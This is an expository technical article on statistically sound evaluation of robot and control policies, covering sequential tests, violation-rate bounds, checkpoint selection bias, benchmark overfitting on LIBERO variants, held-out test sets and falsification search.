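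Far fewer cases are enough to rank two policies when the gap between them is larger. The benchmark includes a fixed subset of 800 cases, chosen at random within each type of change and without looking at any policy's results. It ranks 88 of the 91 pairs of policies in the same order as the full set, and the policies in each of the other three pairs are within 2.3 points of each other on the full set.

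### Tests that stop early

Checking the p-value as results come in and stopping once it falls below 0.05 raises the rate of false alarms, because each check is another chance for it to fall below 0.05 by luck. Evaluators are tempted to do this on a physical robot because every run takes time. If two policies are equally good, one will appear better in about 14 percent of experiments with five evenly spaced checks, and in about 19 percent with ten.

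Sequential tests account for the repeated checks. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) describes one called STEP, designed for robot policies that learn from human demonstrations. The evaluator first chooses a maximum number of runs and a permitted rate of false alarms. Before the first run, a program works out which combinations of successes justify stopping after one run per policy, after two, and so on. It divides the permitted false alarm rate equally among these steps.

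In a towel-folding experiment, one policy succeeded in 28 of 50 runs and the other in 46. STEP would have stopped after 19 runs per policy if the evaluator had set the maximum at 50, and after 23 with a maximum of 500. When the policies perform similarly, STEP makes no decision. The robot policies Octo and OpenVLA put a carrot on a plate in 68 and 76 of 100 runs, respectively, and neither STEP nor the two rival tests found a significant difference. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues estimate that if those were the true success rates, the evaluator would have to allow for about 500 runs per policy to detect the difference. They also warn against treating the lack of a decision as evidence that the two policies are equal.

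STEP uses only each policy's number of successes, so shared starts do not improve its comparison. In the example with 12 and four violations, it would treat every row of the table the same.

N-SCORE, a later test from Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, works with the difference in each pair of runs. It starts with an evidence score X = 1. If the new policy scores r₁ in a run and the old one r₀, both between 0 and 1, it multiplies X by

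1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the test sets before each run, using earlier results only. It stops and declares the new policy better when X reaches 20, which keeps false alarms below 1 in 20.

In this example, a clean run scores 1, a violation scores 0, and ξ stays at 0.5. When both policies have the same outcome at a point, X doesn't change, so agreements don't affect the result of N-SCORE, just as they don't affect McNemar's test. Each point where only A violates multiplies X by 1.5. X is 17.1 after seven such points and 25.6 after eight, which is high enough to conclude that B is safer. If B's four violations were at different points from A's twelve, X would end at 8.1.

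N-SCORE also accepts graded scores, which carry more information than pass or fail. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues applied both tests to 2,000 runs from the TRI LBM Team's study, with 200 runs per policy on each of five simulated tasks. STEP needed 1,280 of these runs using success or failure, while N-SCORE needed 598 using the share of the task the robot had completed.

An evaluator can use safety margins as graded scores after rescaling them to between 0 and 1. But N-SCORE then compares average margins, and a policy with a better average can have more violations. Suppose policy A has a margin of 0.3 m/s from 99 starts and −0.1 m/s from the hundredth, while policy B has 0.1 m/s from all 100. A's average margin is nearly three times B's, even though A has one violation and B has none.

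The N-SCORE test limits the probability of declaring a difference when there is none to 5 percent. The paper states this correctly elsewhere, but one theorem reverses it, stating that once the test has declared a difference, the probability that there is none is at most 5 percent. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 comparisons, ten of them involve a real improvement, and the test detects all ten. It may also raise four or five false alarms among the other 90, so nearly a third of the declared improvements could be false.

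The corrections require more runs when there are many policies, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of policies. *AnyRank* (2026) extends sequential testing to a whole ranking and selects which policies to run next as the evaluation proceeds.

All these tests assume that each run begins from an independent draw from the evaluation distribution. The towel-folding experiment instead ran each policy ten times from each of five chosen starts.

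As an extreme case, suppose two deterministic policies each succeed from half of the region, and their successes are unrelated. The evaluator picks five starts at random and runs both policies ten times from each. The repeats are identical, so each policy's 50 runs give only five separate results. In 34 percent of such experiments, one policy succeeds from at least two more starts than the other, a gap of at least 20 runs out of 50. That gap is a clear difference under any ordinary test that treats the runs as independent, although the policies are equally good over the region.

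Because physical runs vary, ten repeats from the same start give more information than one run. The repeats support a claim about the five chosen starts but can't show what happens from any other start, which matters when success depends heavily on the start, as it did in the shirt-folding data. Even for a claim about those five, stopping early is risky if the evaluator finishes all ten repeats from one start before moving to the next, because a test that stops after 19 runs has covered only two starts.

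A stored list avoids the problem if its points were drawn independently at random and each policy runs once from each point, in the order drawn. The first 19 points are then a random sample, so the evaluator can stop there.

### Two policies or two algorithms

McNemar's test and the sequential tests compare particular trained policies, which is enough for an engineer choosing between two saved networks for a spacecraft. A researcher usually wants to know whether one training algorithm produces safer policies than another. The unit of analysis is then the training seed, because training with a different seed would have produced a different policy.

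The towel-folding experiment compared two saved stages of one training run, after 10,000 and 80,000 steps. It shows that the later network was better, but not whether the extra steps would help as much in another run. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested published networks and say that their uncertainty ranges don't cover differences in training. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues label results by algorithm, such as PPO against DDPG, and N-SCORE needed 267 episodes to separate those two on a pendulum task. More episodes make such a result more certain for the networks tested, but they can't show whether PPO would win again after retraining.

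Suppose an evaluator trains S policies with one algorithm and runs each from N starts of its own. The average violation rate has a variance of about

σ_seed²/S + σ_start²/(S·N)

where σ_seed is the standard deviation of the true violation rates between seeds and σ_start is that of single outcomes from start to start. Take ten seeds whose rates average 20 percent and have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 starts each, the standard error is 3.4 points. With 10,000 starts each, it is 3.2, because the first term hasn't changed. Training 40 policies and running each from 100 starts brings it down to 1.7.

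Seeds can differ by this much. Hamilton and colleagues trained four groups of ten agents in the same way, and the groups' average docking rates ranged from 20 to 47 percent.

To compare two algorithms, the evaluator can reduce each trained policy to a single number, such as its violation rate on the shared points, and compare the two groups of numbers. With three policies per algorithm, each trained from a different seed, the six numbers can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. An exact rank test therefore gives p = 2/20 = 0.1 even if every policy from one algorithm beats every policy from the other. Adding test points cannot lower this minimum, but training four policies per algorithm can lower it to about 0.03.

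Researchers comparing two algorithms sometimes use the same seeds for both and analyse the results as pairs. According to *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, this reduces variance if the shared seed gives both algorithms similar initial conditions, random shocks and learning histories. Two quite different algorithms may soon use their random numbers for different things, and pairing then helps little.

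A paired test can also measure how much the training seed matters. *NeutronGym* runs McNemar's test on two policies that differ only in their seed and reports the share of cases in which both had the same outcome. If that share is low, readers can infer little about any one policy from the algorithm's average.

### No violations in N runs

Now take a single policy that runs from N independent starts without a violation. If its true violation rate is p, each run is clean with probability 1 − p, and all N are clean with probability (1 − p)^N. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

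(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For large N this is close to 3/N.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 19 | 14.6% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

If the true violation rate were above the bound, fewer than one test in 20 would have no violations. The bound is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit, which also covers tests with violations. One violation in 1,000 runs raises the bound from 0.30 to 0.47 percent.

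The first row shows that a sequential test can finish comparing policies after 19 runs, but if the better policy had no violations in those runs, its true violation rate could still be one in seven.

A low violation rate per run can also add up. At 0.30 percent, a spacecraft that docks 100 times has a 26 percent chance of at least one violation. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the evaluator needs about 30,000 runs without a violation, and for one in a million, about three million. That is feasible for a fast simulator but not for most robots.

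The docking policy that Oestreich and colleagues trained docked successfully from all 1,000 of its random starts. They give no confidence bound, but the formula gives an upper bound of 0.30 percent on its failure rate for starts drawn as in their test. Each start was about 20 m from the lunar module, with each position coordinate up to 2 m from its nominal value and each velocity component up to 0.1 m/s from zero. Although every run succeeded, at least one came close to failing. The docking port could be off-centre by at most 0.15 m along each sideways axis, and along one of them the error averaged 0.095 m and reached 0.129 m. A constant sensor error of 3 cm in the wrong direction could have made the worst of these runs fail.

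The derivation multiplies N probabilities of 1 − p, so it holds only if each start is drawn independently from the evaluation distribution. It doesn't apply to a grid, because a policy can fail between grid values. In the 81-point pendulum grid, neighbouring angles are 0.2 radians apart. A policy that fails exactly when the starting angle is more than 0.05 radians from every grid value fails from half the box, but the formula with N = 81 would give an upper bound of 3.6 percent.

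The formula also doesn't apply to hand-picked starts. If a policy had no violations from the 128 corner starts that Oestreich and colleagues used to choose theirs, that would be encouraging about those corners, but the 2.3 percent that the formula gives for N = 128 would be meaningless. Repeated runs from the same start don't count as new draws either. If a policy runs ten times from each of 100 random starts and never violates, the safe choice is N = 100, because the repeats from each start may have been nearly identical.

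Several policies from one algorithm make the bound harder to read. In the pendulum experiments, ten agents trained without a filter had 100 clean runs each. Three bounds follow:

- For any one of the agents, chosen in advance, N is 100 and the violation rate is below 2.95 percent.
- For the average rate of these ten agents, N is 1,000 and the bound is 0.30 percent, provided that each agent had its own random starts.
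- For an eleventh agent trained in the same way, N is 10, because only ten training runs have taken place. Up to 26 percent of training runs could produce an agent that fails at least once in such a test.

If all ten agents ran from the same 100 starts, the bound on their average rises to 2.95 percent. Shared starts give the policies' results a positive covariance, which reduces the variance of differences between policies but increases the variance of their average.

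### When the starts in use are different

The bound applies to the evaluation distribution. When the policy is in use, its starts may come from another distribution. If no start is more than W times as likely in use as in the test, the violation rate in use is at most W times the rate in the test, because each violating start becomes at most W times as common.

For docking, W can be small. Suppose the evaluator draws the deputy's starting distance uniformly between 100 and 150 m, while in use the starting positions are uniform over the volume of the shell. The most distant starts are then 1.42 times as likely in use as in the test, and a bound of 0.30 percent becomes 0.42 percent. If every start in use lies beyond 145 m, W is 10 and the bound is 3 percent. W has no limit for starts that the test could never have produced, so the evaluator has to assume that all of them may fail. For example,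 if every test start was at rest but five percent of deputies in use arrive already moving, the bound on the overall failure rate is a little over five percent.

A pendulum policy with 1,000 clean runs may still violate the constraint from 0.30 percent of its starting box. That is enough for it to fail from every start in the two hardest corners, each about 0.06 radians by 0.08 radians per second, where the pendulum leans furthest and moves outwards fastest. If disturbances in use regularly push the pendulum into one of those corners, the test's bound does not limit how often the policy will fail.

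Robot experiments have shown drops in success this large. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues tested a policy on cleaning up a spill. It succeeded in 80 percent of 50 runs that started from scenes like those in its training data, and in 28 percent of runs with a checkered towel and a taller mug of another colour.

A new test distribution can change the ranking of policies as well as their success rates. In the camera experiment, Zhang, Jin and colleagues also ran three policies with the camera in its new position from the beginning. The success rate of π0.5 fell from 79.5 to 51.3 percent, that of HiMem-WAM from 72.5 to 68.8, and that of X-VLA from 68.2 to 1.3. π0.5 went from leading HiMem-WAM by 7 points to trailing it by 17.5.

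## Reusing the same points

The bound on the violation rate after N clean runs holds only if nobody used those N starting points to produce or choose the policy. People keep a fixed set in order to rerun it, and each use can weaken that condition. Engineers may train on the points, or tune a policy and pick a checkpoint by its results on them. A field may also report results on one public set for years, so that the methods still in use are partly those that happen to do well on it.

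### Picking the checkpoint that passed

A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training. Suppose an engineer saves 20 of them, runs each from the same 100 random starts and keeps one that had no violations. If every checkpoint actually violates the constraint from 2 percent of starts, any one of them passes with probability

0.98^100 = 0.133

and if their failures are independent, the probability that at least one of the 20 passes is

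1 − (1 − 0.133)^20 = 0.94

At least one of the engineer's 20 checkpoints will almost certainly have no violations on the fixed test points, although it is no safer than the others. If it runs from 100 new starts, it has an 87 percent chance of at least one violation.

The usual bound for 100 clean runs is 2.95 percent, which happens to be true here because the real rate is 2 percent. If every checkpoint violates from 3 percent of starts instead, at least one still passes with probability 0.62. A bound that should be wrong at most 5 percent of the time is then wrong 62 percent of the time. The remedy is to divide the 5 percent by the number of checkpoints, which gives

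1 − (0.05/20)^(1/100) = 5.8 percent

This works however the checkpoints' failures are related. With 1,000 starts, the same correction raises the bound from 0.30 to 0.60 percent.

The 0.94 figure depends on the checkpoints failing independently. Suppose instead that all 20 fail in a common part of the region and that each also has its own unrelated failures. Each still violates a safety constraint from 2 percent of starts.

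| Share of each checkpoint's failures common to all 20 | Probability that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.94 |
| A quarter | 0.60 |
| Half | 0.37 |
| Three quarters | 0.22 |
| All | 0.13 |

In the middle row, every checkpoint fails from the same 1 percent of starts, so none can pass unless all 100 points miss those starts. The probability that they do is 0.37. In that case, at least one checkpoint will almost certainly pass, because the points will also miss the other starts from which it fails.

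Checkpoints saved close together in one training run are nearly identical, so they probably share most of their failures. Policies trained from different seeds may share fewer. An evaluator who keeps each policy's result at each test point can measure how much the failures overlap.

Selection is still useful when the checkpoints have different violation rates. If ten of them violate the constraint from 0.1 percent of starts and ten from 5 percent, about nine of the safer ten will pass all 100 points, and the chance that any of the others will is only 6 percent. But the same 100 points can't then give a fair estimate of the selected checkpoint's violation rate.

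Dividing by the number of checkpoints also assumes that the engineer could have listed them all before seeing any results. Tuning breaks this assumption. If an engineer looks at the 12 points where a docking policy failed, changes the reward and trains again, those points have influenced the next policy. A different 12 points might have led to a different change, so dividing by the number of policies tried is no longer correct.

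### Policies that learn the starts

Training on the test points does less harm when they fill the region densely. A thousand starting states cover the pendulum's two-dimensional box well, so a policy trained only on them will probably work between them too. With six variables, the same number of points leaves much larger gaps, and a policy can do well at the points while failing between them.

Stored disturbances make the problem worse. If test point 17 always comes with the same sequence of gusts, a network trained on it can learn to recognize the sequence from the starting state and correct for a gust before it arrives, which it couldn't do in use.

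Reinforcement learning had an extreme version of this problem with Atari games. In the emulator that researchers used, the same actions from the same start always produced the same game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) discusses a program called the Brute, which exploits this by searching for a high-scoring sequence of actions and replaying it without using any input from the screen.

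Researchers first tried to prevent memorisation by varying the start. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, made the agent wait for a random number of steps, up to 30, at the start of each test game. During the game, the agent also took a random action 5 percent of the time. But waiting up to 30 steps gives only about 30 different starts, all close to the beginning of the game. Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead started the agent from positions a human player had reached.

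Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, tested agents on 49 games, both after random waiting and from human starts. Mnih and colleagues' agent had a median score of 93 percent of a human's after random waiting, but only 47 percent from human starts. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver's own agent dropped less, from 115 to 88 percent. Games from human starts could also last longer, so the starts may not explain the whole drop.

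A game with a new start is still deterministic once it begins. Machado and colleagues therefore recommend "sticky actions", where each step has a 25 percent chance of repeating the previous action instead of using the agent's new choice. A memorised sequence of actions soon goes wrong under this rule, whichever start it was made for.

### LIBERO with its starts changed

LIBERO is a public set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows a written instruction, such as putting a bottle in a basket. The standard test has 40 tasks with 50 runs each, and the benchmark includes saved starting states. In *MiniWAM* (2026), for example, the first run of each task uses the first saved state, the second run uses the second, and so on. Many policies tested on LIBERO are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and an instruction and output arm movements.

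By 2025, many of these policies were succeeding in more than 90 percent of runs. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argued that the scores were inflated because the test tasks matched the training tasks except for unnoticeably small changes in the objects' positions. They changed the objects' appearance, their positions, the instruction, the task and the surroundings, and ran three policies 50 times per task.

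The policies mostly failed when the objects' positions or the task changed. On the LIBERO-Goal tasks, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded with the objects in new positions, and π0.5 succeeded in 38 percent of runs. The abstract's claim that performance "collapses to 0.0%" is therefore too strong as a summary of all three.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change. One of these altered the robot arm's starting joint angles by 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians. The table shows the success rates of four of the policies in percent.

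| Policy | Original test | Arm starts in a new pose | Objects added or moved | Camera moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.1 | 31.6 | 1.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 59.7 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 15.8 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 50.3 | 34.3 | 4.3 |

π0 and UniVLA score one point apart on the standard starts, but nearly 44 points apart when the arm starts in new poses.

The size of the drop also depends on what the designers changed. π0 scored zero on LIBERO-Goal when Zhou and colleagues moved the objects in LIBERO-PRO, but 70.4 percent when Fei and colleagues changed the layout in LIBERO-Plus. The layout changes in LIBERO-Plus include adding objects the robot can ignore and shifting the target while keeping its relation to the things around it. LIBERO-PRO swaps objects' positions, so the target can end up where another object was.

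Later results for π0.5 show the same contrast. *Ground, Guide, Act* (2026) ran it for 8,000 episodes on LIBERO-PRO. It succeeded in 92.0 percent of those with a reworded instruction and 80.2 percent with changed objects, but in only 22.2 percent with swapped positions. On LIBERO-Plus, it scored 84.6 percent overall in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). A reader who saw only one of these tests could conclude that π0.5 is fragile or fairly robust, depending on the test.

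### What the policies had memorised

Zhou and colleagues attribute the drops to memorised action sequences and layouts. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached to where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm still carried out the usual task.

Replay alone can't explain these results, though. A policy that, like the Brute, replayed a sequence without using its cameras would be unaffected if one were moved, but moving a camera cut π0's success rate from 94.2 to 15.8 percent. Fei and colleagues also replaced all the camera images with black frames, and success fell to nearly zero. The policies evidently use the images, perhaps to recognise a familiar scene and then make the movements that went with it in training. That would explain both the empty grasp and the sensitivity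 to the camera.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, attribute most of the failure to the part of the network that processes images. They left the rest of π0.5 unchanged and learned a simple rescaling of its visual features, with about 4,000 parameters, from one demonstration per task. The success rate from new camera positions rose from 48.5 to 87.1 percent. This is good evidence that the policy could still control the arm once it received usable visual information. But the method first needed a demonstration under the new conditions, and the experiment changed the view and appearance of the scene, not the starting positions of the arm or objects.

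Part of the measured drop may also come from the benchmark. According to *SimpleMemVLA* (2026), LIBERO-Plus adds a label such as "table 1" to the end of the instruction in six of its seven categories. A policy that starts from a new arm pose therefore also gets an altered instruction. This probably matters little for policies that ignore their instructions, but the test still changes more than one thing at a time. *RoboSeed* (2026) cautions against using the categories to compare causes of failure, because they differ in difficulty and composition. The policy it tested succeeded in 60.8 percent of runs with new arm poses and 94.9 percent with new lighting, but this gap could arise because the benchmark changes the pose more than the lighting.

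A policy that does worse under new conditions may have fitted the stored starts, or it may have learned the whole narrow range they came from and nothing outside it. To find out which, the evaluator can draw new starts from the original range. The policy will do equally well from these if it has learned the range, but worse if it has fitted the stored starts.

Zhou and colleagues didn't make this comparison, but they moved an object gradually away from its usual place. OpenVLA and π0 still succeeded some of the time until it had moved about 0.2 units, so neither depended on an exact position. This suggests that the LIBERO starts' main fault is covering too small a region. If so, new starts from the same region would have given similarly high scores.

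### The new benchmarks become old ones

LIBERO-Plus is now also a fixed public set, with 10,030 test cases that each have a frozen start and a fixed random seed. In the original study, the best total score without training on changed scenes was 69.6 percent. By October 2026, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 87.8 percent overall and 96.2 percent with new arm poses, so the weakness Fei and colleagues found in 2025 is not a permanent limit of such policies.

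Luck in selection explains very little of this rise. With 10,030 independent cases and a success rate near 85 percent, the standard error is about 0.36 percentage points, so choosing the best of 20 equally good policies would raise the reported score by only about 0.7 percentage points on average. The increase would be much larger with only 100 test points.

But the 10,030 cases are less varied than their number suggests. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) points out that they all come from the same 40 tasks, with about 250 versions of each. It gives this as a reason why one run per version is enough, which is reasonable for measuring success on those 40 tasks. However, a method that suits those tasks can improve on thousands of cases at once without improving on a new task.

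Training data can also change what the score means. Fei and colleagues used the tools that generated the tests to collect more than 20,000 successful training runs. After further training on these, a version of OpenVLA-OFT rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent with moved cameras, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent with new arm poses. By contrast, *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains only on ordinary LIBERO and uses the changed cases only for testing. Both kinds of training are legitimate, but only scores from the second show how a policy handles changes it hasn't practised, so a ranking should list the two separately.

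New benchmarks can also take their starting cases from earlier ones. LIBERO-MAX, which Zhang and colleagues built to test changes in the middle of a run, takes 5,600 of its 8,000 cases from LIBERO-Plus and the other 2,400 from LIBERO-PRO.

### Held-out points

The easiest protection is to choose the policy on one set of starts and report its results on another. *Harness VLA* (2026), a system that keeps notes on how to do each task, explores each task from one random seed and reports its results from ten others. In a simulator, the extra starts take almost no effort to generate, and the evaluator runs only the chosen policy from them. On a physical robot, every run used to choose a policy leaves less time for the final test.

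In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) train one policy to keep a simulated vehicle in its lane and another to fly a quadrotor through a loop under a ceiling. For each of ten training seeds, they use periodic ten-episode tests to choose which checkpoint to keep, then run that checkpoint for 1,000 episodes.

Ten episodes are too few to screen for safety. A checkpoint that violates a constraint from 2 percent of starts has an 82 percent chance of completing all ten without a violation. But the final 1,000 episodes would almost certainly reveal one, so the weak selection test doesn't undermine the final result as long as those episodes use new starts.

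Yun and colleagues don't say in their account of the experiments whether the ten starts are separate from the 1,000. If the ten are among the 1,000, the evaluator can leave them out. If the remaining 990 runs are all clean, the upper bound is 0.302 percent instead of 0.299. The possible overlap therefore hardly matters here, though it would matter a great deal if the selection test had used all 1,000 starts.

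The 1,000 quadrotor starts were also reused in a later experiment, which tested retrained policies after two walls were added. Using the same starts makes the two experiments easier to compare. The second result is as trustworthy as the first unless someone used the earlier results to adjust the method, because the starts would then have helped to shape the new policies before the test.

Another of their comparisons shows how selection can inflate a result even when the final test is large. To measure what training with their safety filter adds, they compared the best-tracking of the ten quadrotor policies with an ordinary policy placed behind the same filter. The selected policy's position error was 0.50 m, about 45 percent lower than the ordinary policy's. The average error for all ten was 0.61 m, about 33 percent lower. That is still a substantial improvement, but about a quarter of the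 45 percent reduction comes from picking the best seed.

A held-out set protects against fitting a policy to particular test points, but not against drawing all the points from too narrow a region. If the held-out starting states had come from the same small range as LIBERO's, the policies would probably still have scored well. A set also stops being held out once someone changes the policy in response to its results, so a project with five rounds of tuning needs either five held-out sets or a single final test run after tuning ends.

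### Hidden sets and fresh draws

A third party can enforce that discipline by keeping the starts secret and running the policies itself. If it returns only "pass" or "fail" and developers submit new policies until one passes, every answer before the last is "fail", which gives them almost nothing to tune on. Dividing the 5 percent by the number of submissions then gives a valid bound again. For a policy that passes 1,000 random points within 100 submissions, the bound is 0.76 percent instead of 0.30 percent. If the third party also returns the margin at each point, developers can tune to those points without seeing the starts.

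If the test points are secret, somebody has to pay for the runs and maintain the simulator, and developers can't study their failures. Outsiders also can't check the test for mistakes. If a hidden docking set contained an unrecoverable start, every policy would fail and nobody outside could find out why. Publishing each set when a new one replaces it would at least let people check it afterwards.

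Alternatively, the evaluator can publish the program that generates the starts and draw a new set for each evaluation. Developers may train on as many of these sets as they like, because the aim is to do well across the whole distribution. The random seed has to remain unknown until the policy is final, since anyone with the program and the seed can produce the test set. The seed should also come from a source that nobody involved controls, such as a future lottery result, so that the evaluator can't pick a favourable set.

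Drawing new test points each year makes results harder to compare across years. Suppose last year's policy had 20 violations in 1,000 starts and this year's has 12 in a new 1,000. The gap is about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could easily explain it. Running the old policy from the new starts allows a paired comparison again, but only if someone has kept the network and a simulator that still runs it.

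A small permanent set is useful for this kind of continuity. If a saved policy gives different margins from the same stored starts, the simulator or the laboratory has changed. If the set is large enough, it can also reveal overfitting when a policy does better on it than on fresh draws. If a policy has no violations at 100 permanent points and 20 in 1,000 fresh runs, the clean record would occur by chance about 13 percent of the time. With no violations at 300 permanent points, that probability falls to about 0.2 percent, and the evaluator would have good reason to suspect that the policy had been fitted to those points.

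## Looking for violations between the points

Even a set of starts that nobody has tuned against leaves nearly all of the region untested. If a policy passes at every test point, any remaining violations begin from starts in the gaps between them. An evaluator can calculate the size of these gaps and search them for violations.

### How much room the points leave

A square region with sides of length 1 can be divided into 100 equal cells, with a test point at the centre of each. A corner where four cells meet is 0.0707 from the nearest test points, so a disc of radius 0.07 centred there contains none of them. The disc covers 1.5 percent of the square. A policy could violate its constraint from every starting point in the disc and still pass all 100 tests. With 100 independent random test points, the chance of missing that disc would have been about 0.21.

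The disc in this example is in the worst possible place for the grid. The next table shows how often each design misses a disc that could be anywhere, ignoring the edges of the square.

| Radius of disc | Share of the square | Missed by the grid | Missed by random points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 1.5% | 0.02% | 21% |
| 0.05 | 0.8% | 21% | 45% |
| 0.03 | 0.3% | 72% | 75% |

The grid is much better at catching large patches of failure, but it has almost no advantage with small ones.

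In six dimensions, a grid of a million points at the centres of their cells still leaves room for a ball of radius 0.12 that contains no grid points. The ball spans nearly a quarter of every variable's range but takes up only 0.0015 percent of the region's volume. If a policy failed everywhere in the ball and nowhere else, its violation rate under uniform random starts would be about one in 65,000. A million random draws would put about 15 starts in the ball on average, but they would leave gaps elsewhere.

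### When the points cover the gaps

A result at a test point also covers nearby starts if the safety margin can't change too quickly between them. Suppose that the policy and simulator are deterministic, and that for any two starts x and y in the region

|m(x) − m(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. L is known as a Lipschitz constant. If every start lies within a distance d of some test point, its margin is at most L·d lower than the margin at that point. Margins of at least L·d at all the test points therefore prove that no start in the region leads to a violation.

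For the pendulum's 81-point grid, d is 0.16 if a radian and a radian per second count as equal distances. The margin at the edge of the starting box can't exceed 0.2, because the pendulum already leans by 0.8 radians there. The grid can therefore meet the condition only if L is at most 1.25. If L were 10, the evaluator would need about 4,000 points.

The docking task shows how quickly the number of test points grows in higher dimensions. Suppose every deputy starts at rest, every test point has a margin of at least 0.1 m/s, and the margin changes by at most 0.01 m/s per metre. Then d can be 10 m, and a cubic grid needs about 6,500 points to fill the shell of starting positions. Doubling L multiplies the number of points by eight, or by 64 if the starting velocity also varies.

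A valid L that is small enough to be useful is hard to find, because small differences between starts can grow exponentially during a rollout. With the motor off, the margin of a pendulum near upright changes by about 24 radians per radian of starting lean in a one-second rollout, about 1,160 in two seconds, and about 56,000 in three.

A good policy damps such differences. But L has to hold everywhere in the region, and a single patch where the network does nothing, or pushes the wrong way, can make it very large. The test is meant to rule out such patches.

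An evaluator can calculate a valid L from the network's weights, but the result is usually far too large. Each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a known factor, and multiplying these factors bounds how sharply the action can change. Combining that bound with the equations of motion gives a factor for one step of the simulation, and the evaluator must raise this factor to the power of the number of steps.

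This bound is very loose even for a coasting deputy with no neural network. Along one axis, ignoring the weak orbital terms, each second adds the velocity to the position. If a metre and a metre per second count as equal distances, one step can stretch the distance between two states by a factor of 1.62. Over 1,000 steps, the bound is about 10^209. The actual factor is about 1,000, since two deputies whose velocities differ by one millimetre per second drift apart by only a metre in that time.

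Estimating L from the tests can give too low a value, because the steepest change between tested points is only a lower limit on the true L. In the unit square, suppose the margin is 0.2 everywhere except inside the disc of radius 0.07, where it falls steadily to −0.1 at the centre. The true L is about 4.3, which would require margins of 0.30. The margin is only 0.2 at all 100 points, so the tests would rightly fail to prove the square safe. But an estimate of L from those samples would be zero, and the condition would appear to hold.

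Trained policies can fail in patches this isolated. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) mapped the failures of agents trained with eight algorithms on three simple control tasks, using up to 100,000 tests per agent. Many failures formed solid blocks, mostly where the task was hardest, but others were single points scattered among passing tests. In a task with two starting variables, 100,000 evenly spread tests are spaced only about 0.3 percent of each variable's range apart, so some of the failing patches must have been very small.

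### How falsification works

Falsification is a directed search for a start or disturbance that makes the policy violate a constraint. The evaluator treats the safety margin as a function to be minimised:

1. Decide what the search may change, and within what limits.
2. Run the policy from a few starts and record the margins.
3. Use those margins to propose a new start that might have a lower one.
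4. Run the policy from it, and stop if the margin is negative.
5. Otherwise, go back to step 3 until the budget runs out.

*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic version of this loop. The search minimises robustness, which extends the margin to requirements about timing, such as reaching a target within ten seconds. The policy can be a black box, since the search needs only the starts and the margins.

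One example of the loop uses a crude pendulum policy that applies a torque of −10 times the angle. The region allows leans of up to 0.8 radians and speeds of up to 3 radians per second in either direction. In continuous time, the margin follows from conservation of energy. The search raises the speed to its limit, then raises the lean.

| Run | Lean (rad) | Outward speed (rad/s) | Margin (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|
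| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 3 | −0.08 |

The sixth run violates the constraint. Only about 1.2 percent of this region leads to a violation, so random sampling would need 81 runs on average to find one. A real search would also waste some runs on changes that raise the margin.

The search succeeds quickly because the margin falls steadily towards the failing corner. Suppose another policy always pushes the pendulum straight back towards upright, except in a narrow patch around a lean of 0.1 radians, which contains the only starts that fail. Outside the patch, the policy's margin is 1 minus the starting lean. A search that follows the margin downhill would stop at 0.8 radians, with a margin of 0.2, and miss the failures. Restarting the search from several random points helps only if one of them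 lands in or very near the patch.

Disturbances add many more variables to the search. A separate push on the pendulum at each of 200 steps adds 200, so evaluators often simplify the disturbance. For example, holding each push for a full second reduces the 200 variables to ten.

Search methods differ mainly in how they propose the next run. Hill climbing makes small changes to the best start so far, a genetic algorithm combines and alters several good ones, and Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results and picks a start that looks either dangerous or uncertain. Tree search stores earlier attempts as branches so that it can return to them. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) uses a tree search that creates each new environment by replacing some of the obstacles in an earlier one.

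A different approach is to search a learned model of the system and use the real simulator only to check the results. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) does this with a local optimiser. Sometimes the optimiser stops without a solution, but its last attempt still violates the constraint. The paper doesn't count these attempts as successes, which is fair when judging the method, but an engineer testing a policy should keep them because they are still violations.

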